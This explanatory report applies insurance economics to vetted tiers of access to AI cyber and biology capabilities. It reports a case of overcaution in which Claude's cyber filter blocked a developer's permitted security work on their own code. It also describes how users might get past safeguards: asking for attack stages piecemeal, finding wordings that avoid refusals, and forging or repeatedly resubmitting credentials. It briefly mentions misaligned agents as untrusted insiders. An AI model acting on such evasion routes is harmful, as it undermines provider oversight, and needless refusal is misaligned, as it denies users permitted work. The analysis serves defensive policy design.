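# Adverse selection and moral hazard in tiered access to powerful AI tools

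## Access tiers and the two explanations of misuse

Companies that sell AI systems rarely give every customer the same product. An access tier determines which models a user may run, which safeguards apply and what the user must do to qualify. Safeguards are the refusals that developers train into a model and the separate filters that block or reroute requests. Some tiers are open to anyone who pays, while a vetted tier is open only to users whose identity, organisation or purpose the provider has checked. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relaxes its cyber safeguards for verified security professionals through its *Cyber Verification Program*. Since October 2026 the programme has had three levels. An independent researcher can apply for the lowest with an identity document and a description of the work. The two higher levels admit only organisations and cover offensive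 work such as writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in software.

Suppose a provider finds a higher misuse rate in its upper tier than in its lower one, where the misuse rate is the share of a tier's accounts that misuse the tool over a stated period. The people who sought the upper tier may have been more dangerous to begin with. Or they may have been ordinary users, and the access itself led some of them to do things they would not otherwise have done. The misuse rate is the same under both explanations, but a provider that acts on the wrong one will spend its effort where it does little good. Insurers have long faced the same ambiguity, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

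### The terms and where they come from

Adverse selection means that people who are already riskier are more likely to choose the higher tier. The term comes from insurance, where it describes buyers who choose a policy using knowledge of their own risk that the insurer lacks (Cohen and Siegelman, 2010, *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*). A driver who expects to have accidents wants a policy that pays out on small losses. Likewise, a fraudster who expects ordinary safeguards to get in the way wants the tier with fewer of them.

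Moral hazard means that access makes a person behave more riskily than they would without it. According to the history by Grignon, Hurley and colleagues in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, the economist Kenneth Arrow borrowed the term from the insurance industry in 1963 to describe insured patients who use more care for a given illness than uninsured patients do. The economist Mark Pauly objected in 1968 that this was not immoral, since insurance lowers the price of care and patients respond as any customer would. Pauly's reading applies fairly well to AI, because a tier with fewer refusals reduces the time and trouble of making a harmful request, so someone who would have given up after the third refusal may carry on.

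The comparison with health breaks down in one respect. Economists separate ex ante moral hazard, a change in the probability of the bad event, from ex post moral hazard, a change in its cost once it has happened. Arrow and Pauly wrote about the ex post kind. Health economists have often considered the ex ante kind minor because, as Grignon and colleagues note, the real harm of an illness is pain and the risk of dying, which no policy covers, so people have reason to stay careful. Misuse of an AI system is closer to the ex ante kind, but users mostly lack that reason to be careful because the harm usually falls on someone else.

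Selection can also be advantageous, meaning that people who are already safer are more likely to choose the higher tier. Insurance economics first called this "propitious selection", the idea that cautious people both take precautions and buy insurance, while risk seekers tend to do neither. Hemenway's *Propitious Selection in Insurance* (1992) offered survey evidence that people who obtained motor liability cover were less likely than others to drink and drive. De Donder and Hindriks examine the theory in *Does Propitious Selection Explain Why Riskier People Buy Less Insurance?* because some insurance records link more cover with less risk, the opposite of what the standard account predicts. Cutler, Finkelstein and McGarry suggest that differences in people's preferences may help explain why patterns of coverage vary across insurance markets. The same could happen in a vetted AI tier, since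 a hospital's security team will readily submit its registration papers, while a criminal may prefer not to show a passport.

Uplift is the increase in what a person can accomplish because of AI help. It is the only term here that comes from AI evaluation rather than insurance, which pays for losses but doesn't make anyone more able to cause them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers use the word for a gain in human capability, with particular attention to whether the gain creates or amplifies risk, while researchers on human performance use it for any measurable improvement. The guidelines recommend that experimenters name the AI system, the outcome, the population and the alternative with which the system is compared. The choice of alternative matters a good deal for access tiers, as the arithmetic below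 will show.

### What the provider cannot see

Both problems depend on information asymmetry, in which one party to an arrangement knows relevant things that the other does not. Arrow later called the two forms "hidden information" and "hidden action". Before approving a user, the provider can check a passport, a company registration or a professional certificate, but it cannot check the user's intentions. The user's requests are not enough to determine them either. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a vetted access scheme, gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The user may be planning to repair the code or to attack whoever runs it.

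After approval, an AI provider can in principle read every request that passes through its servers, whereas a motor insurer does not normally observe how fast its customers drive. Anthropic generally requires data retention in its programme for this reason, though it exempts some organisations. But the provider does not see what people do with the output. A working exploit looks the same in the logs whether the user reports the flaw to the software's maintainer or uses the exploit to break into a network.

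### Splitting the gap

The same simple arithmetic separates the two explanations in any comparison between people who chose something and people who did not. *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter on the logic of experiments, introduces it with hospitals. In a 2005 American health survey, people who had spent a night in hospital during the previous year rated their health at 2.79 on average, on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), against 2.07 for everyone else. The gap probably exists because people go to hospital when they are already ill, rather than because hospitals make them ill.

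For access tiers, let Y equal 1 if an account misuses the system during the period and 0 if it does not. Each user has two potential outcomes: Y(1), what the user would do with higher access, and Y(0), what the same user would do without it. Let D equal 1 for users who are in the higher tier and 0 for users in the general tier, and let E stand for an average over a group. Then:

E(Y | D=1) − E(Y | D=0) = E(Y(1) − Y(0) | D=1) + { E(Y(0) | D=1) − E(Y(0) | D=0) }

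The left side is the observed gap in misuse rates. The first term on the right is the access effect, the average difference that access makes to the people who chose the higher tier. The term in braces is the selection effect, the part of the gap that would exist even if everyone had the same access. The observed rate in the higher tier is the average of Y(1) among its users, and the observed rate in the general tier is the average of Y(0) among its users. Subtracting and adding back the average of Y(0) among higher-tier users splits the gap into the two terms. We cannot observe this last average, because those users did have access.

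A hypothetical provider has 90,000 general users, of whom 0.2 percent (180) misuse the system, and 10,000 higher-tier users, of whom 1.0 percent (100) do. The table splits this gap of 0.8 percentage points between adverse selection and moral hazard under two assumptions about what the higher-tier users would have done with only general access.

| | Mostly selection | Mostly access |
|---|---|---|
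| Misuse rate of higher-tier users, observed | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Misuse rate of the same users without higher access | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Selection effect | 0.7 points | 0.1 points |
| Access effect | 0.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Misusing accounts that closing the tier would prevent | 10 | 70 |

The provider's records are the same in both columns. If 0.9 percent of the higher-tier users would have misused the system even with general access, closing the tier prevents only 10 of the 100 misusing accounts, and the other 90 continue as general users. If 0.3 percent would have, closing it prevents 70. Either way, 9,900 users who did nothing wrong lose higher-tier access, or 990 for each misusing account prevented in the first case and about 141 in the second.

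Advantageous selection can completely hide the effect of access, so a higher tier can increase misuse even when its misuse rate is the same as the general tier's. Suppose both tiers have a misuse rate of 0.2 percent, which means that 20 of the higher tier's 10,000 users misuse the system. If those 10,000 users are unusually careful people who would have misused it at a rate of 0.05 percent with only general access, then higher-tier access caused 15 of the 20 cases.

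Three cautions apply to the calculation. First, Y(0), misuse with general access, depends on what else is available. OpenAI expects many providers to offer models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight models that anyone can download, and the better these alternatives are, the less a refusal changes. Second, the access effect in the formula covers only those who chose the tier. The other 90,000 may respond differently if the provider opens the tier to them. Third, the example treats all misuse as known, but providers notice only some of it, and the detection rate may differ between tiers. If the provider in the example caught all misuse in the higher tier but only half of it in the general tier, the true general rate would be 0.4 percent and the true gap 0.6 percentage points, not 0.8.

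### Which remedy fits

If access never makes anyone safer, the 100 misusing accounts in the selection case consist of 90 users who would have misused the system with or without the tier and 10 who misuse it because of the access. The danger comes mainly from who these users are, so the fitting remedy is better vetting, through stricter checks on identity and purpose or conditions that honest applicants can meet easily and dishonest ones cannot. Economists call this screening. But applicants turned away from the higher tier are still customers in the general one, where 90 of the 100 would still misuse the system. Vetting reduces total misuse by more than 10 accounts only if the provider also closes or watches the accounts it has identified. Vetting alone can still prevent serious harm where the higher tier allows much worse harm per account, which a count of accounts does not capture.

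In the access case the proportions are reversed, and 30 users would have misused the system anyway while 70 would not. Even a perfect test of intentions at application would miss the 70, who had no bad intentions then, unless it could also forecast who would give in to temptation. Tighter limits and monitoring suit this case better. The provider can cap what an account may do, keep records for review, and withdraw access at the first sign of trouble. Monitoring also helps somewhat against the other 30, so a provider who does not know which case it is in has some reason to prefer monitoring.

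### More attempts and more successful attempts

A misusing account may achieve a great deal or nothing at all. To get from misuse to harm, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm of a given type of attack as a product:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

AI can raise any of the three factors. The first two make up the access effect. Access may lead people to make more attempts, which is moral hazard, and it may make the attempts they would have made anyway more likely to succeed, which is uplift. Suppose a group of users would make 100 attempts with general access and succeed in 10 percent of them, giving 10 successes. With higher access they make 200 attempts and succeed in 20 percent, giving 40. The extra attempts alone would have added 10 successes, and the better odds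 alone would also have added 10. The remaining 10 require both changes, so there is no unique way to divide the 30 added successes between moral hazard and uplift.

The success rate can also change by a larger proportion than any single skill does. Anterola and colleagues model an attack that must pass through several stages, with its chance of success equal to the product of the chances of passing each one. With five stages and a 50 percent chance at each, about 3 percent of attempts succeed. With a 60 percent chance at each, almost 8 percent succeed, about two and a half times as many.

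How much each channel matters in practice is uncertain. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack. To estimate the effect of AI, they used AI-simulated experts and, for one of the nine, human cybersecurity experts. They distinguish "volume uplift", an increase in the number of attacks, from "efficacy uplift", an increase in the probability that an attack succeeds. Volume uplift is broader than moral hazard because it includes new attackers as well as existing attackers who try more often. No single factor dominated across the nine models. The estimates are structured guesses about the AI of 2025, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as how many people would attack and how often, than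 about probabilities of success. Moral hazard affects one of those quantities, the number of attempts.

The chance that someone attempts misuse and the chance that the attempt succeeds also call for different evidence. An experiment that assigns everyone the same task can measure success, but not who would have tried the task unprompted. The two are also linked, because people are more inclined to attempt what they expect to work, so uplift may produce moral hazard. Some risk models do not separate adverse selection from moral hazard. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor for each way of releasing a model. Their illustrative values are 1 for an interface open to the public, below 1 for restricted access and possibly above 1 for open weights. A low factor for restricted access could reflect safer people or more careful behaviour under supervision, and the factor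 alone does not show which.

Neither adverse selection nor moral hazard explains the damage an AI agent can do without its user asking for it. Many AI systems now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the word misuse only for cases in which the user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm. It distinguishes these from misalignment, in which the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and mistakes, in which the system causes harm without realising it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance. Closing a tier would prevent harm from misalignment and mistakes, so the harm is an effect of access. But no user has behaved any worse, and a provider that logs the harm against the user's account will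 mistake it for moral hazard. Vetting the user does little to prevent it. For misalignment, the paper proposes treating the AI system itself as an untrusted insider, and monitoring and restricting what it can do whoever is using it.

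## What current access programmes require and unlock

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the conditions for joining their vetted tiers, and both have tested how much more their models do in the higher tiers. The rules show whom a provider can turn away, and the tests show what admitted users can get from the tool that general users cannot. Neither involves observing users, so they cannot be used to estimate a misuse rate or to divide that rate into a selection effect and an access effect. The most detailed rules concern cybersecurity.

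### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anyone can use the generally available Claude models to review code, patch known flaws and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but safeguards block most other cyber work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026), defenders had had two ways past the safeguards for the previous six months. Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure the most critical software access to Claude Mythos, a restricted model. An earlier version of the Cyber Verification Program gave vetted professionals a single level of relaxed safeguards on other models. The expansion merged the two into the current programme.

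Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins, analysing malware and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access adds attacks carried out with the target's permission, including penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weak points) and writing exploits. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems whose failure could endanger lives or markets, such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that carry payments between banks. The main conditions, from Anthropic's current rules, are these:

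| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence beyond identity and a description of the work | None | Proof of a security programme, or of standing as a testing firm | Authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
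| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None set |

An individual applicant needs a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a company's in-house team must document its employer's security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws) that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm can qualify with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security and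 a redacted document from a recent job.

Anthropic wants evidence it can check at the source, such as a public registry, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. But it takes the applicant's word on many of the security conditions. Organisations attest that they use secure logins, and at the two higher tiers they also attest that they control their staff's devices, restrict outgoing network traffic and run background checks. Anthropic and the US government review Specialized Access applications together. Reviews for Red Team Access have been taking longer than the target because of high demand, and applicants who qualify for a lower tier get it while they wait. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, which helps an honest firm that forgot a certificate but also gives a dishonest one an easy way to learn what passes.

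Members must usually accept data retention, though organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the programme without it. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent in every tier, and it can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees a violation. Members who want to do security work for their own customers need separate approval. In the version open to service firms, the customer receives a finished report and does not prompt the model.

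From 15 December 2026, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant login, which uses a second proof of identity that a fake website cannot capture and reuse. It bans long-lived API keys from the same date. An API key is a string of characters that lets software use an account, so anyone who copies the key can use the account too. Until that date, keys must expire within seven days.

Anthropic may check far fewer people than get access. On its Team plan, approval switches on Defense Access for every user in the organisation, and the administrator cannot limit it to the security staff. Larger customers can assign access by role or workspace, and at the two higher tiers they may add only members of the team named in the application. A developer in the Defense tier may therefore find that Claude has become more permissive without having applied. These users are useful for studying selection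 because their employer made the choice for them.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model able to work on software for hours or days at a time. It promised verified defenders less friction, set aside $10 million in usage credits for defensive work and reserved its most permissive models for invited researchers. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the three levels in place by May: ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with relaxed filters for verified defenders, and a separate model named GPT-5.5-Cyber. In the announcement's example, which uses one published vulnerability, ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write an exploit. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking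 the live website and tried it on a local test service.

In August OpenAI reorganised these levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue relaxes safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work. Red also gives access to models trained specifically for cybersecurity and is meant for penetration testing and exploit development. The boundary between the two has moved with each release. Under OpenAI's rules of late 2026, Blue users get relaxed safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but only Red users get them on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Red users need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model.

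An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device needed to log in. Organisations describe their security capabilities and the work they want to do. OpenAI then weighs the risk against the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It says that buying its products does not guarantee entry. Members may not extend their access to customers or outside users.

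After approval, an administrator or user still has to switch on the relaxed safeguards. In OpenAI's coding application, the switch is off by default and works request by request, so the same person can send one request under ordinary safeguards and the next under relaxed ones. These records could help researchers study moral hazard by comparing requests within one account, though users decide when to flip the switch and will presumably do so for the riskier tasks.

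### Biology, and rules that apply to requests

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mythos 5 went to a restricted group of users with some safeguards removed, while the public got Fable 5, which passes certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, trigger this switch when they detect a restricted task or harmful output. The weaker model was Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August.

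Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked in this way, knowing that it would frustrate legitimate users. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites the company's figure that fallbacks across all restricted subjects occurred in under 5 percent of sessions. In August Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's training rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Most questions about symptoms or laboratory results now get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic also loosened its restrictions on cyber requests. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version is allowed to search for software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them.

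Routing does not vet users, so it can reduce uplift but cannot separate safe users from dangerous ones. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner who send the same question both get an answer from the weaker model, and neither can apply for an exception within Fable 5. How much uplift routing removes depends on the gap between the two models. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities in biology that they could not find elsewhere, and that Opus 5 could not help as much.

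Anthropic relaxes the biology safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for verified professionals through a separate programme, the Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the programme began in partnership with the US government, initially as a way for life sciences professionals to use Mythos models for research and development. Approval under the Cyber Verification Program leaves the biology safeguards in place at every tier.

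The strictness of the general tier also affects who applies for a vetted one. When Fable 5 blocked nearly all biology, a doctor with routine questions had a reason to seek special access. Once routine questions get through, the people with the most reason to apply are those whose work is close to the dangerous material, whether their purposes are good or bad. Loosening public safeguards could therefore raise the misuse rate in the vetted tier even if no vetted user behaves worse.

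### What each tier unlocks in tests

Two sets of tests directly measure the difference between tiers, both using a script in place of a human user. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times under each tier's safeguards on each of the ten challenges in CyScenarioBench, which require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. OpenAI built the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, which measures how often a model responds to requests for things like exploit chains and login bypasses. The results come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

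| Test | Model | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 0 of 50 succeeded, all blocked at the first prompt |
| CyScenarioBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | Defense Access | 4 of 50 succeeded, 46 blocked at some point |
| CyScenarioBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | Red Team Access | 34 of 50 succeeded, none blocked |
| Completion rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 1.5% |
| Completion rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
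| Completion rate | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| Completion rate | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

In Anthropic's test, the large increase in success comes between Defense and Red Team Access, which seems to remove the whole barrier for this kind of task. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 succeeded 67.6 percent of the time with no cyber safeguards, against 68 percent under Red Team Access. The 67.6 percent figure must come from a different number of runs or a different way of scoring, since no whole number of successes in 50 attempts produces it. Red Team users are still blocked from actions such as deploying ransomware, which is part of what separates them from Specialized Access.

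The Defense figure is less certain than it looks. The fifty attempts covered only ten challenges, so they are not independent, and all four successes could have come from a single challenge that happened to resemble defensive work. A block "at some point" may also come after the model has completed several useful stages. A patient attacker with Defense Access could also ask for the harmless-looking stages one at a time and do the rest by other means.

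OpenAI's numbers are puzzling at first, because Daybreak Blue removed the outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol and the completion rate rose by only half a percentage point. The explanation is that a request has to pass two barriers. The filters outside the model must let it through, and the model must then be willing to answer. As a formula:

completion rate = share of requests the model would answer × share of those that the filters let through

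Without the filters, the completion rate was 2.0 percent, so the model itself refused 98 percent of the test's requests. With the filters on, the rate was 1.5 percent, so they blocked about a quarter of the requests the model would have answered. To raise the rate above 2.0 percent, OpenAI had to train a version of the model that refuses less. That version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is built on GPT-5.6 Sol and answered 95.0 percent of the requests.

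In the Anthropic test, the model and its training stayed the same, and changing the safeguards for each tier raised the result from zero to 34 of 50. The two tests are too different to compare the companies' safety, since one counts completed operations and the other counts answers. Still, they suggest that the main barrier was outside the model in Anthropic's case and inside it in OpenAI's. A provider can lift a filter outside the model for one account and restore it the next day. Trained refusals are the same for everyone who uses the model, so a provider that relies on them has to build a second model for its vetted users and then guard it.

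The 2.0 percent figure comes from a test of advanced offensive requests, for which OpenAI recommends Red, so it does not show that Daybreak Blue is useless to defenders. Nor does it show that Blue is safe in the wrong hands. The same GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access performed best on ExploitBench, a demanding test in which an agent turns a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine into a working exploit. It could hardly have done so while refusing 98 percent of exploit work, so its refusals must depend heavily on the wording and setting of a request. Someone with Blue access who finds the right setting may get answers to well over 2 percent of such requests.

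GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on an easier test of exploit writing and worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI said in May that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber primarily to be more permissive and did not intend a large gain in skill. A user who moves up a tier mostly gets a model that is willing to do more of what the lower-tier model could already do. This saves a skilled attacker time and arguing with the model, but it may determine whether a novice gets a working exploit at all. Neither test can measure these effects because neither included human users.

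### What the requirements can do

An access requirement can reveal something about the applicant, discourage misconduct after approval, or keep unauthorised people out of the account. Many requirements do more than one of these.

| Requirement | Reveals who the user is | Deters bad conduct | Prevents account theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document, selfie, business registration | Yes | Partly, since the provider knows whom to ban or report | No |
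| Certificates, vulnerability credits, accreditation | Yes, including a track record | Partly, since the holder has a reputation to lose | No |
| Description of the work, promise that tests are authorised | Weakly, on the applicant's word | Yes, by fixing what counts as a breach | No |
| Data retention and monitoring | Only afterwards, through requests | Yes | No, but may expose a theft |
| Caps of 75 and 25 users | No | Partly, since a small group is easier to watch | Partly, with fewer logins to steal |
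| Security keys, phishing-resistant login | No | Slightly, by making accounts harder to share | Yes |
| Short-lived API keys, or none | No | No | Yes |

The requirements aimed at adverse selection are the ones that reveal something about applicants, and professional credentials probably reveal more than a passport. Identity checks don't show what someone intends, and they can fail, as an error in Daybreak's verification showed in August 2026. A credit for reporting a vulnerability shows that someone found a dangerous flaw and, at least once, handed it over to be fixed. But credentials also select for skill, so the people who can document two years of successful break-ins are the ones who could do the most damage if Anthropic has misjudged them. They may also gain the least from access, since they could do much of the work without it.

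A requirement sorts honest applicants from dishonest ones only if it is harder for the dishonest ones to meet. A security key doesn't do this, because a fraudster can get one about as easily as a researcher can. It is still worth requiring because it helps protect vetted accounts from theft. Account theft is neither adverse selection nor moral hazard, since the thief was never selected into the tier and the account's owner has not changed their behaviour. But the thief's misuse is recorded under the vetted account, so unless the provider discovers the theft, its vetted users will look worse than they are.

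Data retention is the main defence against moral hazard, and Anthropic grants exemptions from it to organisations it already trusts with its strongest models. That is sensible if the risk lies in admitting the wrong organisations, but if access itself changes how organisations behave, Anthropic would be least able to see the change in those it has exempted. Anthropic plans to address part of this problem with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible companies keep the data in storage they control while safeguards against misuse continue to operate.

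### Who is shut out

Anthropic bars individuals from its two higher tiers, whatever their record, and does not offer its programme on its free plan. OpenAI's August announcement described both Daybreak tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations, but its later rules close Red to individual applicants, with a few existing exceptions. A freelance researcher who writes exploits for a living therefore has to join or form an organisation, or use other tools.

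Organisations can be ineligible for reasons that have little to do with their own conduct. Anthropic considers whether an organisation's main business is defence, whether its identity can be confirmed, whether a government could compel it to share its access, and who the work is for. Anthropic is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because those customers might repurpose the capabilities. Most customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service cannot join because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of flagged activity that the programme requires.

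Selection complicates any later comparison between tiers. The people in Red Team Access wanted it, work for an organisation that applied, and passed Anthropic's review. If they misuse Claude less than general users do, the review may explain the difference, or careful organisations may be more likely to apply.

People who are refused access may switch to another tool. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, describes a software developer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for simple security flaws in their own project. Claude found one that a one-line change could fix, but then the cyber safeguards stopped the work and Claude pointed the developer to the verification programme. Anthropic's usage policy allows security research on one's own systems, so the filter blocked a legitimate request. The developer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an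 open-weight model. This is one person's account and does not name the Claude model involved, though the post drew more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News. An attacker blocked by the same filter could have switched just as easily.

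## Economic models of who seeks access and how they behave

When a filter blocks someone's request, that person can give up, switch to another tool, or try to qualify for a higher tier with real or forged documents. Economists analyse such choices by comparing the benefits and drawbacks of each option for the person. Their models show when an entry test keeps dangerous applicants away and when the threat of punishment restrains people who already have access. Most models of AI access use assumed numbers instead of records of misuse, so they are better at showing which quantities matter than at predicting how much misuse will occur.

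### Tests that sort applicants

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how hidden differences in quality can destroy a market. The owner of a used car knows whether it is reliable, but a buyer does not and will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of the best cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw. A vetted tier could lose its careful users in the same way. Suppose 900 careful users and 100 dangerous ones share a tier, and the provider can't tell them apart, so it tightens the safeguards for everyone. If half of the careful users leave and the dangerous ones stay, the dangerous share rises from 10 percent to about 18 percent, which gives the provider a reason to tighten the safeguards again.

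A test can stop the unravelling if passing it costs more for the people it is meant to exclude. In Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), employers pay 2 to workers they believe are productive and 1 to everyone else. A unit of education costs a productive worker 0.5 and an unproductive worker 1. If employers require 1.5 units for the higher wage, a productive worker will spend 0.75 on education to earn the extra 1, but an unproductive worker would have to spend 1.5 and so does not study. The requirement sorts the workers correctly even if education teaches them nothing useful.

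The same reasoning gives a condition for access tiers. Let V be what the higher tier is worth to a user, over and above the best alternative, and let C be what it costs that user to pass the test. The test sorts users when

V(legitimate) ≥ C(legitimate) and V(malicious) < C(malicious)

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proves a version of this for networks of AI agents that advertise their abilities to one another. In its model, reliable and unreliable agents gain equally from holding a credential, so the credential separates them if it costs reliable agents no more than that gain and costs unreliable ones more. Access tiers are harder to protect because a malicious user may gain far more than a legitimate one. Suppose a security researcher gains $5,000 from the higher tier and spends $1,000 on the paperwork, while an extortionist would gain $20,000. The paperwork requirement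 keeps the extortionist out only if faking the evidence costs more than $20,000, so it would fail if a $3,000 false identity were enough to meet it.

Real tests also make mistakes. If an applicant passes with probability q and each attempt costs C, applying is worthwhile when q × V is greater than C. An extortionist with a 30 percent chance of passing expects $6,000 from a $3,000 attempt, and so applies. With one attempt each, 30 percent of such applicants would get in. If they can keep reapplying, as Anthropic allows every seven days, nearly all will eventually get in unless the provider recognises them or makes each new attempt more expensive.

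AI can weaken a test by making imitation easier. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models people of high and low ability who demonstrate their ability through a piece of work. The work can distinguish them because the less able need more effort to reach the same quality. When only the less able use AI, this difference in effort shrinks, and under some conditions everyone produces work of the same quality, which then reveals nothing about ability. The difference grows again once the more able also use AI. Among the evidence that access programmes accept, a written description of planned work is probably the easiest for AI to imitate. A public credit for discovering a vulnerability is harder to fake, though a model that finds vulnerabilities also makes the credit easier to earn.

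A provider can also let users sort themselves by offering a choice of terms. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976), by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, explains how this works in insurance. Insurers who cannot observe a customer's risk can offer full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one. People who expect to have accidents choose full cover because a gap in cover would cost them a lot, while people who expect few accidents accept partial cover for the lower price. The safer customers lose out, since they would have preferred full cover at a price that matched their risk.

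An AI provider would need a condition that dangerous users dislike much more than safe ones do. One candidate is to require users to register the systems they will test and let the provider check their requests against that list. A penetration tester already has such a list in the client's contract, while an attacker would have to name the victim or forge the victim's consent.

Competition can undo tiered access. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that when high-risk customers are rare, a rival insurer can offer a single policy that everyone prefers, and the market may then have no stable set of contracts. An AI provider that checks its users could face the same problem, because the rarer malicious users are, the more honest customers will resent the checks and the more easily a rival without checks can attract them.

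### Why price does not sort by risk

If a provider screens applicants by charging them all the same price, it admits those who value the tier most, and they may be the people it wants to keep out. If the provider in the example charged $8,000, the researcher would stay away and the extortionist would pay. Someone using a stolen credit card wouldn't bear the cost at all.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, show how a profit-seeking monopolist would design its tiers. Each buyer has a number of tasks and a value for doing each one accurately, and the seller observes neither. The seller does best with menus that combine a fixed fee with charges for use, and with higher markups for heavier users, which resembles the plans that AI companies actually sell. In the main version of the model, a single index summarises a buyer:

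index = value per task × (number of tasks)^(1 − a)

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly results respond to the amount of text processed. Suppose a is 0.5, and both quantities run from 0 to 1. A security tester with a value of 0.4 on every possible task has an index of 0.4. An extortionist with a value of 0.8 on a quarter of the tasks has an index of 0.8 × 0.5, which is also 0.4. When the seller can limit only the total amount of use, the two buyers get the same package at the same price.

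Bergemann and colleagues also consider a seller that controls how a buyer divides use between tasks and can separate buyers by their value per task. Buyers in the model differ in what they will pay and how much they use, but not in the harm they may do, so a defender and an attacker with the same value per task and the same number of tasks would make the same choice. Ordinary paid plans may still attract more or fewer dangerous people than free ones, but the seller does not set prices to achieve that.

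### Detection and penalties

Screening deals with people who plan misuse before they apply. The standard model of misconduct after approval follows Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A user misuses the tool when the gain is greater than the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty:

gain > probability of detection × penalty

Suppose the penalty is $40,000, including lost access, legal costs and damage to the user's career. A malicious applicant would gain $20,000 from misuse but first has to buy a false identity for $3,000. An honest professional, whom the provider approved long ago, now sees a chance to gain $10,000 by breaking the rules.

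| | Probability of detection 0.5 | Probability of detection 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Malicious applicant's expected profit | 20,000 − 3,000 − 20,000 = −$3,000, so does not apply | 20,000 − 3,000 − 4,000 = $13,000, so applies |
| Approved user's expected profit | 10,000 − 20,000 = −$10,000, so obeys the rules | 10,000 − 4,000 = $6,000, so breaks them |

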